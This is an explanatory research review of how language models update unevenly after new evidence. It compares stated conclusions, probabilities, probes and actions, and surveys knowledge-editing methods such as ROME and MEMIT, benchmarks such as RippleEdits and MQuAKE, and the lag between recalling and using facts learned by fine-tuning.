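# Uneven updating in language models: how conclusions, probabilities, internal representations and actions change after new evidence

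## What it means for parts of a model to update unevenly

A language model updates unevenly when new evidence changes one part of what it does but not another, although both depend on the same fact. For example, a user who has long lived in Seattle mentions to a personal assistant that they are setting up the utilities in a new apartment in Austin. The assistant then correctly answers "Austin" when asked where the user lives, but when the user asks for weekend ideas, it drafts a plan that only makes sense in Seattle. *When Memory Updates but Behavior Does Not* (Sun and He, 2026) uses a draft of this kind as its worked example, and *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) turns such cases into a benchmark.

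People usually check whether a model has taken in a fact by asking it about that fact. This check misses a failure like this one because the model answers correctly.

In this report, a model's "belief" means only what some measurement indicates the model treats as true. Using the word does not imply that the model experiences or understands anything.

### How new evidence reaches a model

Current language models are transformers, a type of neural network. They split text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turn each token into a long list of numbers and pass these lists through a stack of layers. In each layer, an operation called attention lets each position in the text use information from earlier positions. The network's weights are parameters learned during training, and they stay the same across users and prompts. Its activations are the intermediate values it computes from a particular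 text.

Evidence in the prompt changes the model's activations during that run but not its weights. *When Thoughts Become Memory* (Chlon and Huang, 2026) describes context as a state that the frozen model computes afresh in every forward pass, meaning each run of the network over a text. Removing the sentence about Austin from the prompt therefore removes its effect. Assistants with long-term memory mostly work this way too, using software that stores notes outside the model and adds some of them to later prompts.

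Training changes the weights, so its effects carry over into every later run. Fine-tuning continues the training of a finished model on new text. A knowledge edit is an attempt to replace one fact with another, usually by changing the weights, though it can also be done with an instruction in the prompt. *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (Hase, Hofweber and colleagues, 2024) points out that the standard weight edit directly makes a new output more probable after only one prompt, such as "Cowboy Carter" after "Beyoncé's latest album is". Any other outputs that should change as a result will do so only if the model generalises from that edit.

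The line between updating a model through its prompt and updating it through fine-tuning is less sharp in the mathematics than in practice. *Learning without training* (Dherin, Munn and colleagues, 2025) derives that running a transformer block with a context gives the same output as running it without the context but with a small, temporary change to some of its weights. That change lasts only as long as the context does, whereas changes from fine-tuning persist. Whether the two routes also lead to different behaviour is best tested by supplying the same information once in the prompt and once through fine-tuning, as *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues, 2025) does.

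### Five readouts of one belief

A readout is one way of measuring what a model believes. Suppose a model manages a web service that runs on server A, with server B in reserve, and an error report comes in. The belief to measure is that server A has a fault.

| Readout | How an experimenter obtains it |
|---|---|
| Stated conclusion | Ask "Does server A have a fault?" and record the answer |
| Stated probability | Ask how likely a fault is and record the number |
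| Continuation | Supply a log that breaks off after "Status of server A:" and record the probability the model gives to "faulty" as the next token |
| Probe | Train a small classifier to tell faulty from healthy servers by the model's activations, then apply it to this case |
| Action | Let the model choose between leaving traffic on A and moving it to B |

The probe is a tool for reading the internal representation, the pattern of activations that carries information about the fault. An action can be any choice with consequences in the task, such as a move, a bet, a tool call or a recommendation.

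The probability a model assigns to an answer is distinct from the confidence it states in writing. In an example from Hase and colleagues, a model can express 80% confidence in an album title by giving the title a probability of 0.8, or by giving a probability of 1 to a sentence that includes both the title and a statement of 80% confidence. An edit that raises the title's probability to 0.95 need not change the confidence the model states in writing.

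The distinction wouldn't matter for an ideal reasoner. In *Same Answer, Different Future*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) note that such a reasoner derives every readout from a single posterior (the probability of something once the evidence is in), so any disagreement between readouts comes from the model. But a transformer isn't designed with a single place that stores the probability of a fault and that every output must use. Each question puts different tokens at the end of the text, which changes what attention retrieves from the earlier text. Li and colleagues propose that each readout is only a fresh estimate from the tokens it attends to. On that account, a question about the user's address could draw on the remark about utilities, while a request for weekend ideas could draw on years of chat about Seattle.

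Readouts can come apart even at a single position in the text. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) sets out the algebra for a model that must pick one of two answer tokens. The choice depends only on the sign of one number,

m = u · h,

where h is the final vector of activations and u is the difference between the output vectors of the two tokens. A linear probe on the same activations computes w · h, with a vector w of its own. If evidence shifts h by Δ, the probe's reading moves by w · Δ and the answer's margin by u · Δ. In two dimensions, with w = (1, 0), u = (0, 1) and Δ = (3, 0), the probe moves by 3 and the margin by nothing. The new information is in the activations, and the answer is what it was before.

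Training could still teach the readouts to agree. Hase and colleagues doubt that it does so reliably, because the pretraining text and the human ratings used in later tuning are both static. Neither stage requires a model to take in a changed fact and adjust the rest. They grant that tuning for truthful, non-contradictory answers pushes models towards a somewhat coherent picture of the world. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, offer a way to test the opposing hypothesis, that all of a model's outputs reflect a single belief. They posit one hidden number between 0 and 1 for each case, which every output reflects with some noise. If that number, inferred from some outputs, predicts the others, it makes sense to speak simply of the model's belief. Otherwise, one has to say which readout is meant.

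No single readout can serve as the standard for judging the others. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) warn in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* that a stated probability may have no connection to any decision. They treat a reported belief as an account of an agent's choices only if it contains all the information about the outcome that the choices reveal, and the choices shift as the report shifts. A probe can find information that doesn't affect what the model does, so Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, measure availability and use separately. Actions are a coarse measure, because a model may move the traffic whether it puts the chance of a fault at 0.55 or 0.95.

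### What a coherent update requires

For facts that are either true or false, the standard is logical consequence. A model that accepts a new fact must also accept what follows from it and reject what contradicts it. If the user now lives in Austin, the user lives in Texas, keeps Central time and needs weekend plans that start from Austin. Researchers call these further changes ripple effects. The classical theory of such revisions is AGM, named after Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson. Under AGM, an agent facing a contradiction should give up the beliefs that explain and inform least.

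However, logic often does not determine which other beliefs should change. Hase and colleagues imagine a model learning that Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau are compatriots. Both could be American, both Canadian, or both something else, and a test that accepts only one of these answers grades the model on a choice that the new fact does not determine. AGM also does not represent degrees of belief.

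For those the standard is Bayes' rule, which is easiest to use in its odds form. The odds of a hypothesis are its probability divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 0.2 means odds of 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25. The likelihood ratio of a piece of evidence is the probability of seeing it if the hypothesis is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the hypothesis is false. Then

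posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio,

and odds of o convert back to a probability of o / (1 + o).

Suppose the prior probability of a fault in server A is 0.2. Leaving traffic on a faulty server carries a loss of 1, and so does moving it off a healthy one. If the probability of a fault is p, the expected loss is p for leaving the traffic and 1 − p for moving it, so moving it is better once p exceeds 0.5.

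Suppose an error report now arrives, of a kind that appears in 80% of cases with a fault and 10% of cases without one. Its likelihood ratio is 8, so the odds of a fault rise from 0.25 to 2 and the probability from 0.2 to 0.67. The model should now move the traffic. If such reports instead appeared in 40% of cases without a fault, the ratio would be 2, and the odds would rise to 0.5 and the probability to 0.33. The model should then assign a higher probability to a fault than before but still leave the traffic where it is.

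So an action that stays the same after new evidence may still be the right one. In this example, a report with a likelihood ratio below 4 should change the stated probability but not the action, and a model that switched servers after the weaker report would be overreacting. What Okcu and colleagues call the belief–action gap quantifies this distinction as the expected value an agent loses by its action compared with the best action under its own belief. At a belief of 0.33, staying is the best action, so the gap is zero. At 0.67, the expected loss is 0.67 from staying and 0.33 from switching, so staying leaves a gap of about 0.33.

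All this depends on how bad each kind of error is. Smolin and Wilder use the general rule that if missing a fault is r times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold for acting is 1 / (r + 1). With r = 3, the threshold drops to 0.25, and the weaker report is enough to justify switching. If the prompt doesn't specify r, an experimenter has to infer it from the model's other choices. Otherwise, the experimenter can't tell whether an action is stale or reflects a different judgment of how bad an outage is.

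The standard does not require the model to start from a sensible prior. *BASIL* (Atwell, Heydari and colleagues, 2025) asks a model for its prior and likelihoods, computes the posterior they imply, and compares it with the posterior the model states. If a model gives a prior of 0.2 and puts the likelihood of the evidence at 80% if the hypothesis is true and 10% if it is false, its stated posterior should be 0.67, whatever the real state of the server.

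### Three meanings of "different rates"

The least precise claim about two readouts is that they update at different rates, which can mean that one changes less than the other given the same evidence. After the stronger error report, a model's stated probability might rise from 0.2 to 0.67 while the probability implied by its continuation rises only to 0.33, as if the likelihood ratio had been 2 rather than 8. However, some readouts compress all probabilities towards the middle, so they move less whatever the evidence. Li and colleagues correct for this by dividing a readout's response to the old evidence by its response to the new evidence, which cancels any compression common to both. They use this ratio to help distinguish a belief's content (what it predicts now) from its weight (how much new evidence it takes to shift it).

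Uneven updating can also mean that one readout lags another, needing more evidence, conversation turns or training before it makes the corresponding change. A threshold for acting can easily be mistaken for a lag. Suppose two independent reports, each with a likelihood ratio of 3, raise the chance of a fault from 0.2 to 0.43 and then to 0.69. The stated probability should rise after the first report, but the action should change only after the second, when the probability passes the threshold for moving traffic off server A. The action would lag if the model kept the traffic there until a third or fourth report.

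The remaining possibility is a gap that is still there when training has stopped. Dai, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize*, give definitions that keep it apart from a lag. They follow two accuracies during fine-tuning: A_mem, on direct questions about the new facts, and A_gen, on questions that require reasoning with them. The accuracy gap is the difference at the last step of training, T_max:

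ΔA = A_mem(T_max) − A_gen(T_max).

The temporal lag is

ΔT = T_gen − T_mem,

where each T is the earliest point from which the accuracy in question stays perfect for a set number of epochs (passes through the training data). A fact that the model never learns to use has no T_gen, so Dai and colleagues leave such failures out of the lag. A short average lag can thus sit beside a large gap. And if a study stops training early, what would have been a lag looks like a gap that lasts.

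### What a study has to measure

Comparing a model's readouts only after the evidence cannot show that they updated unevenly, because they may have disagreed beforehand. Suppose that after the stronger report, the model's stated probability is 0.67 and its continuation implies 0.4. If they were 0.2 and 0.08 before the report, the odds in both have grown about eightfold, so the update was even. A study therefore needs to measure at least two readouts of the same belief, each before and after the same evidence.

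To show that parts of a model updated unevenly, a comparison has to test the same belief after the same evidence. Whether server A has a fault now and whether it will fail this week are different questions, with different correct answers. In assistants with memory, a search step decides which notes enter each prompt, so two runs may receive different evidence. If the note about Austin reached the run that answered the question but not the run that planned the weekend, the agent as a whole is still inconsistent, but the inconsistency comes from the search step.

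An earlier answer in the same conversation can also bias a later one towards it, so Yamin and colleagues elicit beliefs and actions in separate contexts. But models often write out reasoning before they answer, and chance affects each word, so two runs from an identical prompt may reach different conclusions. Smolin and Wilder therefore distinguish the model, which is a set of weights, from an instance, which is those weights plus a particular text. Researchers need repeated runs to tell whether a difference between readouts is larger than the difference between instances.

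Wording also adds noise. Li and colleagues measure how far a readout moves when only the phrasing changes, and use this as a floor when they test whether two readings are equivalent. For a probe, the corresponding precaution is to test it on cases it did not see in training, from both before and after the evidence, because a probe that has become less accurate will look just like a representation that has not updated. For actions, the precaution is to present the same decision in several forms. Smolin and Wilder state one threshold as a probability of 33%, as a miss that is twice as bad as a false alarm, and as a bet at two to one. If a model acts under one of these framings but not another, while its stated probability stays the same, it is sensitive to framing, which is not evidence that its action lags behind its belief.

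## Editing one fact and testing what follows from it

Knowledge edits offer a simple test of whether a model updates evenly. An experimenter chooses the new fact, checks that the model states it, and then asks about other facts that depend on it. Both steps normally measure stated conclusions, so a gap between the results is a gap between beliefs that should change together rather than between two measurements of the same belief.

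### How ROME changes a stored fact

Researchers who edit models usually write a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Lionel Messi, team, Paris Saint-Germain). An edit replaces the object, for instance with Inter Miami. Locate-and-edit methods look for the part of the network that seems to hold the triple and change the weights there. The best known is ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which Kevin Meng and colleagues introduced in 2022.

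ROME treats the feed-forward part of a transformer layer as a store of keys and values. Unlike attention, this part processes each position in the text separately. Its first half turns the activations at a position into a vector k, the key. Its second half multiplies the key by a weight matrix W to produce the value, v = Wk. When the text mentions Messi, the key identifies him and the value carries what the model has learned about him.

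*EngramEdit* (Cai, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual steps for editing a fact. The method picks a layer and takes the key k* at the last token of the subject's name. With all weights frozen, it adds a vector to the layer's output and tunes that vector until the model predicts the new answer. The resulting output is the target value v*. Finally, the method changes W so that k* produces v* without the added vector.

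For this last step ROME uses a formula that He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions*, set out:

W′ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v* − Wk*) / ((C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*).

The matrix C summarises the keys that ordinary text produces, and including it limits how much the edit changes the outputs for those keys. The added term is a column vector multiplied by a row vector, so it has rank one.

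Multiplying out shows how far the edit reaches. For any key k, the layer's output moves by

(v* − Wk*) × s, where s = (C⁻¹k*)ᵀk / ((C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*).

For the edited key, s is 1. In the simplest case, where C is the identity matrix and all keys have the same length, s is the cosine of the angle between the two keys. A rewording whose key has a cosine of 0.8 with the original then gets 80% of the shift, and a key at right angles gets none. The reach of an edit therefore depends on how similar other keys are to the edited one, and the formula has no term for what follows from the fact.

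The experiments below also use several other methods. MEMIT extends ROME to many facts at once and spreads the change over several layers. AlphaEdit allows only changes that leave the layer's output the same for a chosen set of other facts. MEND trains a second network to convert the gradient for the new fact (the direction to move the weights to make the answer more likely) into a weight change.

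### RippleEdits

Early tests of editing checked whether a model gave the new answer, even when the question was reworded, and kept its answers about unrelated subjects. Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, argued that these tests leave out everything the new fact implies. Their benchmark, RippleEdits, draws on Wikidata, a public database of triples, and tests facts within two links of the edit. They report 5,000 edits, but the groups they list add up to 4,000. Of these, 2,000 are real facts that had recently entered Wikidata, 1,000 put a false object in a randomly chosen fact, and 1,000 do the same for well-known people and places. Each edit has about 19 to 27 test questions on average.

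The questions fall under six criteria. Cohen and colleagues illustrate all of them with one invented edit, which makes Nicholas Carminowe a sibling of the musician Prince.

| Criterion | What should hold after the edit |
|---|---|
| Logical generalisation | Prince is a sibling of Carminowe |
| Compositionality I | The professions of Prince's siblings include Carminowe's |
| Compositionality II | The siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records (Prince) include Carminowe |
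| Subject aliasing | Carminowe is a sibling of Prince Roger Nelson |
| Preservation | Tyka Nelson is still a sibling of Prince |
| Relation specificity | Prince's mother is the same as before |

Cohen and colleagues applied MEND, ROME and MEMIT to models of up to 20 billion parameters. As a baseline, they left the weights unchanged and put the edit in the prompt, in a sentence that began "Imagine that". This also let them test GPT-3 (175 billion parameters), whose weights were not public. They kept only edits that had worked and questions that relied on facts the model could recall before the edit. A low score therefore means that the model failed to combine the new fact with the others, or that it could no longer recall something it had recalled before.

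The table gives some of their scores, in per cent, for the edits to randomly chosen facts.

| Model | Method | Logical generalisation | Relation specificity | Average of all six criteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J (6 billion) | ROME | 53.8 | 39.4 | 48.8 |
| GPT-NeoX (20 billion) | ROME | 61.6 | 50.7 | 58.3 |
| GPT-NeoX (20 billion) | Edit in the prompt | 78.6 | 61.9 | 81.0 |
| LLaMA (7 billion) | ROME | 54.3 | 38.9 | 48.7 |
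| LLaMA (7 billion) | Edit in the prompt | 71.1 | 69.6 | 82.5 |
| GPT-3 (175 billion) | Edit in the prompt | 69.0 | 100 | 90.3 |

Across all three groups of edits, the weight-editing methods averaged between 38% and 66%. Putting the edit in the prompt beat ROME by more than 10 points on GPT-NeoX and by 29 points on LLaMA. Scores on aliases were high, at least 86.8% in every case. The methods had different weaknesses on the other criteria. With GPT-2 XL, MEND scored higher than ROME on logical generalisation (39.1% against 26.5%) but much lower on both kinds of composition (17.0% and 13.6%, against about 38% for ROME on each).

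Edits about popular subjects carried over less often to the facts that follow from them. ROME's logical generalisation score on GPT-J was 53.8% for random subjects and 5.5% for popular ones. Cohen and colleagues suggest that this is because an edit to a popular subject affects more facts.

When an edit failed to spread to a related fact, the model usually abstained or gave wrong or irrelevant text instead of repeating the old answer. Cohen and colleagues sorted 200 failures by hand for each combination of three models and two methods (ROME and the prompt). The old answer came back in 10% to 32% of failures, depending on the combination. In LLaMA after ROME, 20.5% of failures repeated the old answer, 45% were abstentions such as "unknown", and 34.5% were wrong or irrelevant text.

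The comparison with the prompt is a little unequal, because attention can retrieve a sentence in the prompt whenever a question needs it, while a weight edit must work with no reminder. The sentence does take up space in every run, though. The models are also old by now, but newer ones show the same ranking. *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested Llama 3.1, Mistral and Qwen3, among others, and found that a method that retrieves the new fact as text and adds it to the prompt beat every method that edits weights.

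### Questions that chain several facts

MQuAKE, a benchmark that Zexuan Zhong and colleagues also published in 2023, focuses on questions that require chaining two to four facts. In one case, the edits make the Portuguese football coach Fernando Santos a British citizen and Emmerson Mnangagwa the United Kingdom's head of state. The model must then name the head of state of Santos's country of citizenship. Zhong and colleagues found that edited models usually recalled the new facts but often failed to answer questions that required chaining them.

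In *Addressing the Reasoning Gap*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) used ROME to edit GPT-2 XL and got 61.5% on direct questions about the new facts but only 12.5% on chained questions. MEMIT scored 46.8% and 8.5%, and AlphaEdit 48.7% and 9.5%. Ordinary fine-tuning on new facts produces a related failure, known as the two-hop curse.

Some of this drop is expected, because a chain fails if any link fails. If the model recalled each link independently 61.5% of the time, it would answer 38% of two-link questions correctly, 23% of three-link questions and 14% of four-link questions. ROME's scores were 17.8%, 9.8% and 8.5%. By this rough estimate, imperfect recall explains a good part of the drop, but ROME gave only about half the expected number of correct answers at two and three links.

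### Why the change does not spread

Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?*, looked for the cause in the weights that two facts share. For a fact x with question q_x and answer a_x, and a related fact y, they compute

GradSim(x, y) = cos(∇P(a_x | q_x), ∇P(a_y | q_y)),

where each gradient lists how much every weight affects the probability of that answer. A small step along the first gradient changes the probability of the second answer in proportion to the dot product of the two gradients. If they are nearly at right angles, training on x barely touches y, however tightly logic connects them.

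In GPT-2 XL and LLaMA-2 7B, this similarity correlated with how well an edit spread, with coefficients of up to 0.85. But the points fall into two clusters, which Qin and colleagues attribute to successful and failed edits. Two clusters can produce a high correlation even when the relation within each is weak. Qin and colleagues also say they haven't shown a causal link.

After an edit made Leonardo DiCaprio a citizen of Syria, both models also completed "Leonardo is not a citizen of" with "Syria". The gradients for a statement and its negation were very similar, so the edit changed the negated statement in the wrong direction. In a bilingual model, edits in one language hardly affected the other, and the gradients for the two versions of a fact had a similarity near zero. High gradient similarity therefore predicts that editing one statement will change the other, but this helps only if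 both answers should change in the same way.

Another explanation is that the edited layer runs too early. To answer a two-step question without writing out the steps, a model has to find the intermediate answer in its earlier layers and look up the second fact in later ones. Suppose an edit moves the Burj Khalifa to Spain, and the question is which country contains the tallest building in the world. If ROME has put the edit in layer 5, the model may not identify the building as the Burj Khalifa until after that layer has run, when it is too late to use the edit. Researchers call this problem "hopping too late".

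He and colleagues tested this by using ROME to edit different layers of GPT-J. In 240 cases the edited fact was the first step of a two-step question, and in 359 it was the second. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Edited layer | Edit is first step: direct question | Edit is first step: two-step question | Edit is second step: direct question | Edit is second step: two-step question |
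|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 92.5 | 28.3 | 79.7 | 3.9 |
| 10 | 89.6 | 22.5 | 72.1 | 6.7 |
| 15 | 72.5 | 14.2 | 52.6 | 8.9 |
| 20 | 31.7 | 3.3 | 28.1 | 10.0 |

Edits to first-step facts work best in early layers and edits to second-step facts in late ones, as the explanation predicts. The raw scores understate the trend for second-step facts, because late edits are also harder to recall directly. Dividing each two-step score by the matching direct score gives 5% at layer 5 and 36% at layer 20. Recall falls for a separate reason, which follows from the formula for s. He and colleagues compared the key from the original prompt with the key from a reworded one and found that their cosine similarity fell from about 0.80 at layer 5 to about 0.50 at layer 25, so a reworded question gets less of the shift in late layers.

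No single layer suits both roles, and an editor can't know in advance which role a fact will play. He et al. therefore wrote each edit into six layers at once. Average accuracy on two-step questions rose to 31.6%, from 16.1% with the best single layer. But the share of neighbouring facts that the model still got right fell from 76.3% to 17.0%, and its text became repetitive. These losses make the method more useful as evidence for the explanation than as a remedy.

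Zhao and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by mapping circuits. A circuit is the small set of components and connections that carries out a particular computation. To find it, they ran a model on a question and on a copy with a different subject, then estimated how much each connection contributed to the difference in the answers. In GPT-2 Large, two-step questions relied on feed-forward layers near the start, another group around layers 17 to 22, and both attention and feed-forward components near the end. In one example, they compared a question about the language associated with Crytek, the developer of the computer game *Crysis 2*, with a two-step question that named only the game. The second question used extra components, mostly in the middle and late layers. On this account, ROME edits the place where a fact is stored but leaves those later components unchanged, so the model can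 recall the fact but not reason with it.

Zhao and colleagues then trained only the parts of the network in the circuit. On 1,000 MQuAKE cases with GPT-2 Large, this method scored 73.2% on direct questions and 67.7% on chained ones. Training only the feed-forward layers scored 58.9% and 26.0%, which fits the idea that storage alone is not enough. Yet training the whole network, including the later components, scored only 61.4% and 39.3%, so including the right components in training doesn't guarantee a good result. The circuit method also uses information that an ordinary editor would lack. Each circuit is found using a chained prompt built from the facts of the case, so the researchers must know beforehand which chain of facts the edit needs to work for.

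### What happens when the model writes out its reasoning

If the second lookup comes too late within one run of the network, writing down the intermediate answer should help. Once "Burj Khalifa" is in the text, the next run can use all its layers to look up the building's location. This works only if the model still recalls the edited fact correctly in the middle of a long piece of reasoning.

Ren and colleagues found that editing a fact often does not change a model's answers to questions that depend on it. They edited DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a small model that reasons in writing before it answers, and asked both direct questions about the edit and questions that depend on it through aliases, reversed relations or causes. After a single edit, ROME scored 36.0% on the direct questions and 18.0% on the dependent ones. AlphaEdit scored 43.0% and 8.9%. SCR, the retrieval method that puts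 the new fact in the prompt, scored 85.0% and 41.9%. When they applied all the edits one after another, ROME dropped to 1.0% and 0%, while SCR scored 90.0% and 45.3%.

In Ren and colleagues' case studies, an edited model could give the correct new answer as the next token, then return to the outdated fact in its written reasoning. Sometimes it invented a plausible explanation to keep its reasoning coherent, or stopped addressing the question. Ren and colleagues do not report how often any of this happened. It probably happens in part because ROME does not erase the old answer, and a long chain of reasoning gives that answer many more chances to reappear. He and colleagues found that the old answer was still among GPT-J's ten most probable tokens after 46% of edits.

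The most recent gains suggest that written reasoning helps more when the model can easily recall a fact from different wordings. Some new models have an additional memory that stores a learned vector for each short sequence of tokens, which they look up as they process text. Cai and colleagues' method, EngramEdit, changes only these vectors and fits the changes to several phrasings of each fact at once. After 2,000 edits to LongCat-Flash-Lite, a model with 68.5 billion parameters, the new answer was more probable than the old one on 99.5% of the edited prompts and 97.0% of unseen rewordings. The score on neighbouring facts that should stay the same fell from 86.8% before editing to 85.2% afterwards.

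Chained questions remained much harder. On MQuAKE, the edited model answered 9.5% of two-link questions when it had to reply at once. With step-by-step reasoning, it answered 36.9% of two-link, 20.1% of three-link and 15.1% of four-link questions. Its overall score with reasoning was about 25%, nearly three times that of ordinary fine-tuning, the best competing method tested. According to Cai and colleagues, reasoning helps because each written step names an entity, and the name triggers the edited vectors. But reasoning lowered the scores of several competing methods. The comparison includes neither ROME nor an edit in the prompt, and the method works only on models that have this kind of memory.

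### Connected facts that change when they should not

An edit can also change facts that should have stayed the same. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization*, measured both this error and the failure to update related facts for five methods on GPT-J, using edits from RippleEdits. On average, 62.5% of the facts that should have changed did so, and 64.7% of the facts that the model had known and should have kept were wrong afterwards. AlphaEdit correctly changed more of the related facts than ROME (66.8% against 60.5%) but also corrupted more of the facts that should have been kept (71.2% against 65.9%), so it would have looked better on a test that counted only the correct changes. Corruption was worst where the facts to be preserved lay close together inside the model.

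Edited models often give the new answer to questions it doesn't fit. After editing DiCaprio's nationality to Syrian, Qin et al. found that models answered "Syria" when asked which language he speaks. He et al. measured this error in two-step questions after editing the fact needed for the first step. They removed the first step's answer from the model's options and counted how many more questions it then got right. Before editing, that answer had blocked 3.2% of the correct replies the model could otherwise have given. This rose to 29.8% after a ROME edit in layer 5 and to 55.8% after edits in six layers.

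The affected facts can be unrelated to the edit. *CLARE-ty Amid Chaos* (Baser, Yildiz and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an edit to a political fact that changes an answer about music. The paper's measure, CLaRE, compares the activations that two prompts produce at the last token of each prompt's subject, in the deepest layer that appears to store facts. If the activations point in similar directions, an edit to one fact should affect the other.

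They tested the measure on 1,000 pairs of facts, three models and five editing methods. Its rank correlation with the size of the disturbance was between 0.70 and 0.92, compared with 0.31 to 0.69 for gradient similarity. But they picked the pairs to cover a wide range of disturbances, which tends to give higher correlations than a random sample would. A disturbance here means a shift in the model's output probabilities or in the scores behind them, so the model's answer may stay the same. In GPT-J, Kate Winslet's citizenship was similar enough to 1,257 other facts, out of 11,427, that editing it counted as a high risk to them.

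Ren and colleagues offer a geometric explanation for why small edits can do so much harm. Activations vary a lot in some directions and hardly at all in others. A shift of 0.02 is twice the normal variation in a direction that varies by 0.01, but negligible in one that varies by 10. For ROME and MEMIT, larger shifts relative to normal variation were correlated with lower scores on dependent questions (rank correlations of −0.86 and −0.81). AlphaEdit showed no significant correlation, so the explanation doesn't fit every method equally well.

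Fine-tuning produces the highest error rates, above those of locate-and-edit methods. In *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) built FactProp, a network of 432,562 facts in which two facts are neighbours if they share an entity. They used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, to teach models falsehoods such as "Lyon is the capital of France". They then repeated questions the models had answered correctly before the training, about facts up to five links from the falsehood. About 36% of the answers became wrong across four models, and an average of 79.8% became wrong in Qwen3.5-9B alone.

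Models were most likely to get a fact wrong when many other facts mentioned the same answer. Zhang and colleagues therefore protected a small set of these popular facts by penalising any change in the model's output on them during training. This lowered the rate for Qwen3.5-9B from 79.8% to 68.0%, whereas protecting randomly chosen facts lowered it to 74.7%.

It is less clear that the errors spread along the links. In Qwen3.5-9B, the error rate fell only from 93.9% at one link to 74.6% at five. Zhang and colleagues check for general damage with 50 unrelated questions. But when they trained the same model on 100 updates at once from another benchmark, it also got wrong 89.9% of the known facts that shared no entity with any update. Much of what looks like spreading may therefore be general damage from this way of training.

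### Edits that leave their consequences open

All these scores require a list of what should change and what should not. Hase and colleagues object that a new fact often doesn't determine that list. In their example, knowing that two people are compatriots doesn't settle which country they share. Cohen and colleagues partly agree, saying it is unclear how to determine automatically which facts an edit should affect.

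Their own example of a counterfactual edit, which moves Rome from Italy to France, shows the difficulty. They say this changes both the Colosseum's country and the language spoken in Rome. The Colosseum's country does change if the building is still in Rome, and the edit gives no reason to doubt that. But the change of language doesn't follow, because it depends on when Rome became French. If France had annexed Rome last year, people there would still speak Italian, and if the city had been French for centuries, they would probably speak French. The edit also leaves open whether Italy has a new capital or one that lies abroad. A bare triple doesn't include this history, though a longer prompt or a set of synthetic documents could supply it.

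Even the edit that illustrates the six criteria has this problem. Under relation specificity, Prince's mother must stay the same when he gains a sibling, Carminowe. Yet one of the rules Cohen and colleagues use to generate questions infers a person's mother from a sibling's mother. That rule could assign Prince's mother to Carminowe or Carminowe's mother to Prince, and the two might also share only a father.

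Messi's move to Inter Miami is a real update, so more of its consequences can be checked against facts. His league changes because the club plays in Major League Soccer, while his nationality stays the same. Cohen and colleagues also expect his country of residence to change, which is likely but not certain, and can be checked. The triple has no date, so it doesn't indicate whether the old fact was a mistake or has expired. Messi did play for Paris Saint-Germain, so a model should still name that club when asked about 2022. If it answers "Inter Miami", it has applied the update too widely.

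The objection therefore hardly affects questions about aliases, or chains in which every other link stays fixed, so most of the evidence from MQuAKE still holds. It matters most for logical generalisation. Cohen and colleagues examined 100 such questions put to GPT-3 with the edit in the prompt. The model had declined to answer 49 of them, and "unknown" is a sensible reply to a question that the edit leaves open. False edits do not fully explain the low scores, though, because GPT-3 scored 33.3% on logical generalisation for real, recent facts and 31.0% for false ones about popular subjects. A benchmark would have to separate the questions that an edit settles from those it leaves open, and accept more than one answer to the open ones, to distinguish a failure to update from reasonable caution.

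## Fine-tuning on new facts, where recall comes before use

Tests of knowledge edits compare a model before and after a single change. Fine-tuning goes over the same facts many times, so researchers can also test the model between passes to see when it starts to recall a fact and when it starts to use it. Dai and colleagues ran such tests and found that a model starts using a fact several passes after it starts recalling it, if at all. They call this the Knowing–Using Gap.

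### Measuring the lag

The facts came from STaRK, a public knowledge base, and covered biomedicine and academic publishing. Dai and colleagues turned each fact into a question and fine-tuned models only on these questions. Before fine-tuning, the models answered at most 6% of a sample correctly, so nearly all the facts were new to them.

The held-out questions combine facts. In one chaining question, a model that has learned that embryos express the protein IGFBP3 and that the drug mecasermin targets IGFBP3 must name the drug that targets the proteins embryos express. An intersection question asks what two things have in common, such as which protein carries two given drugs. The training facts determine the answers, so the tests avoid the problem of edits whose consequences are unclear. Intersection is the easier test because a model that has memorised which protein carries one of the drugs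 can repeat that answer.

Dai and colleagues report both the accuracy gap at the last epoch and the temporal lag, T_gen − T_mem. To measure the lag, they trained a fresh copy of the model for each held-out question, on only the facts needed to answer it, and tested the model after each of 30 epochs. T_mem is the first epoch at which the model recalls all of those facts. T_gen is the first of ten consecutive epochs at which it answers the question correctly. The table gives results for chaining on the biomedical facts, with LoRA and with full fine-tuning, which changes all the weights.

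| Model | Training | T_mem | T_gen | Lag (epochs) | Chaining accuracy at epoch 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | LoRA | 10.9 | 16.9 | 6.0 | 32% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | LoRA | 10.4 | 15.0 | 4.6 | 30% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Full | 2.5 | 4.6 | 2.1 | 61% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Full | 2.4 | 7.9 | 5.5 | 32% |

Recall was perfect by the end in all four cases. With LoRA, about two thirds of the chaining questions never became answerable, so the gap between recall and use never closed for them and there is no lag to measure. Intersection questions ended at 85% to 94% accuracy. Their lag was under 3 epochs with LoRA but 6 to 12 with full fine-tuning, so a method that memorises faster does not always make facts usable sooner.

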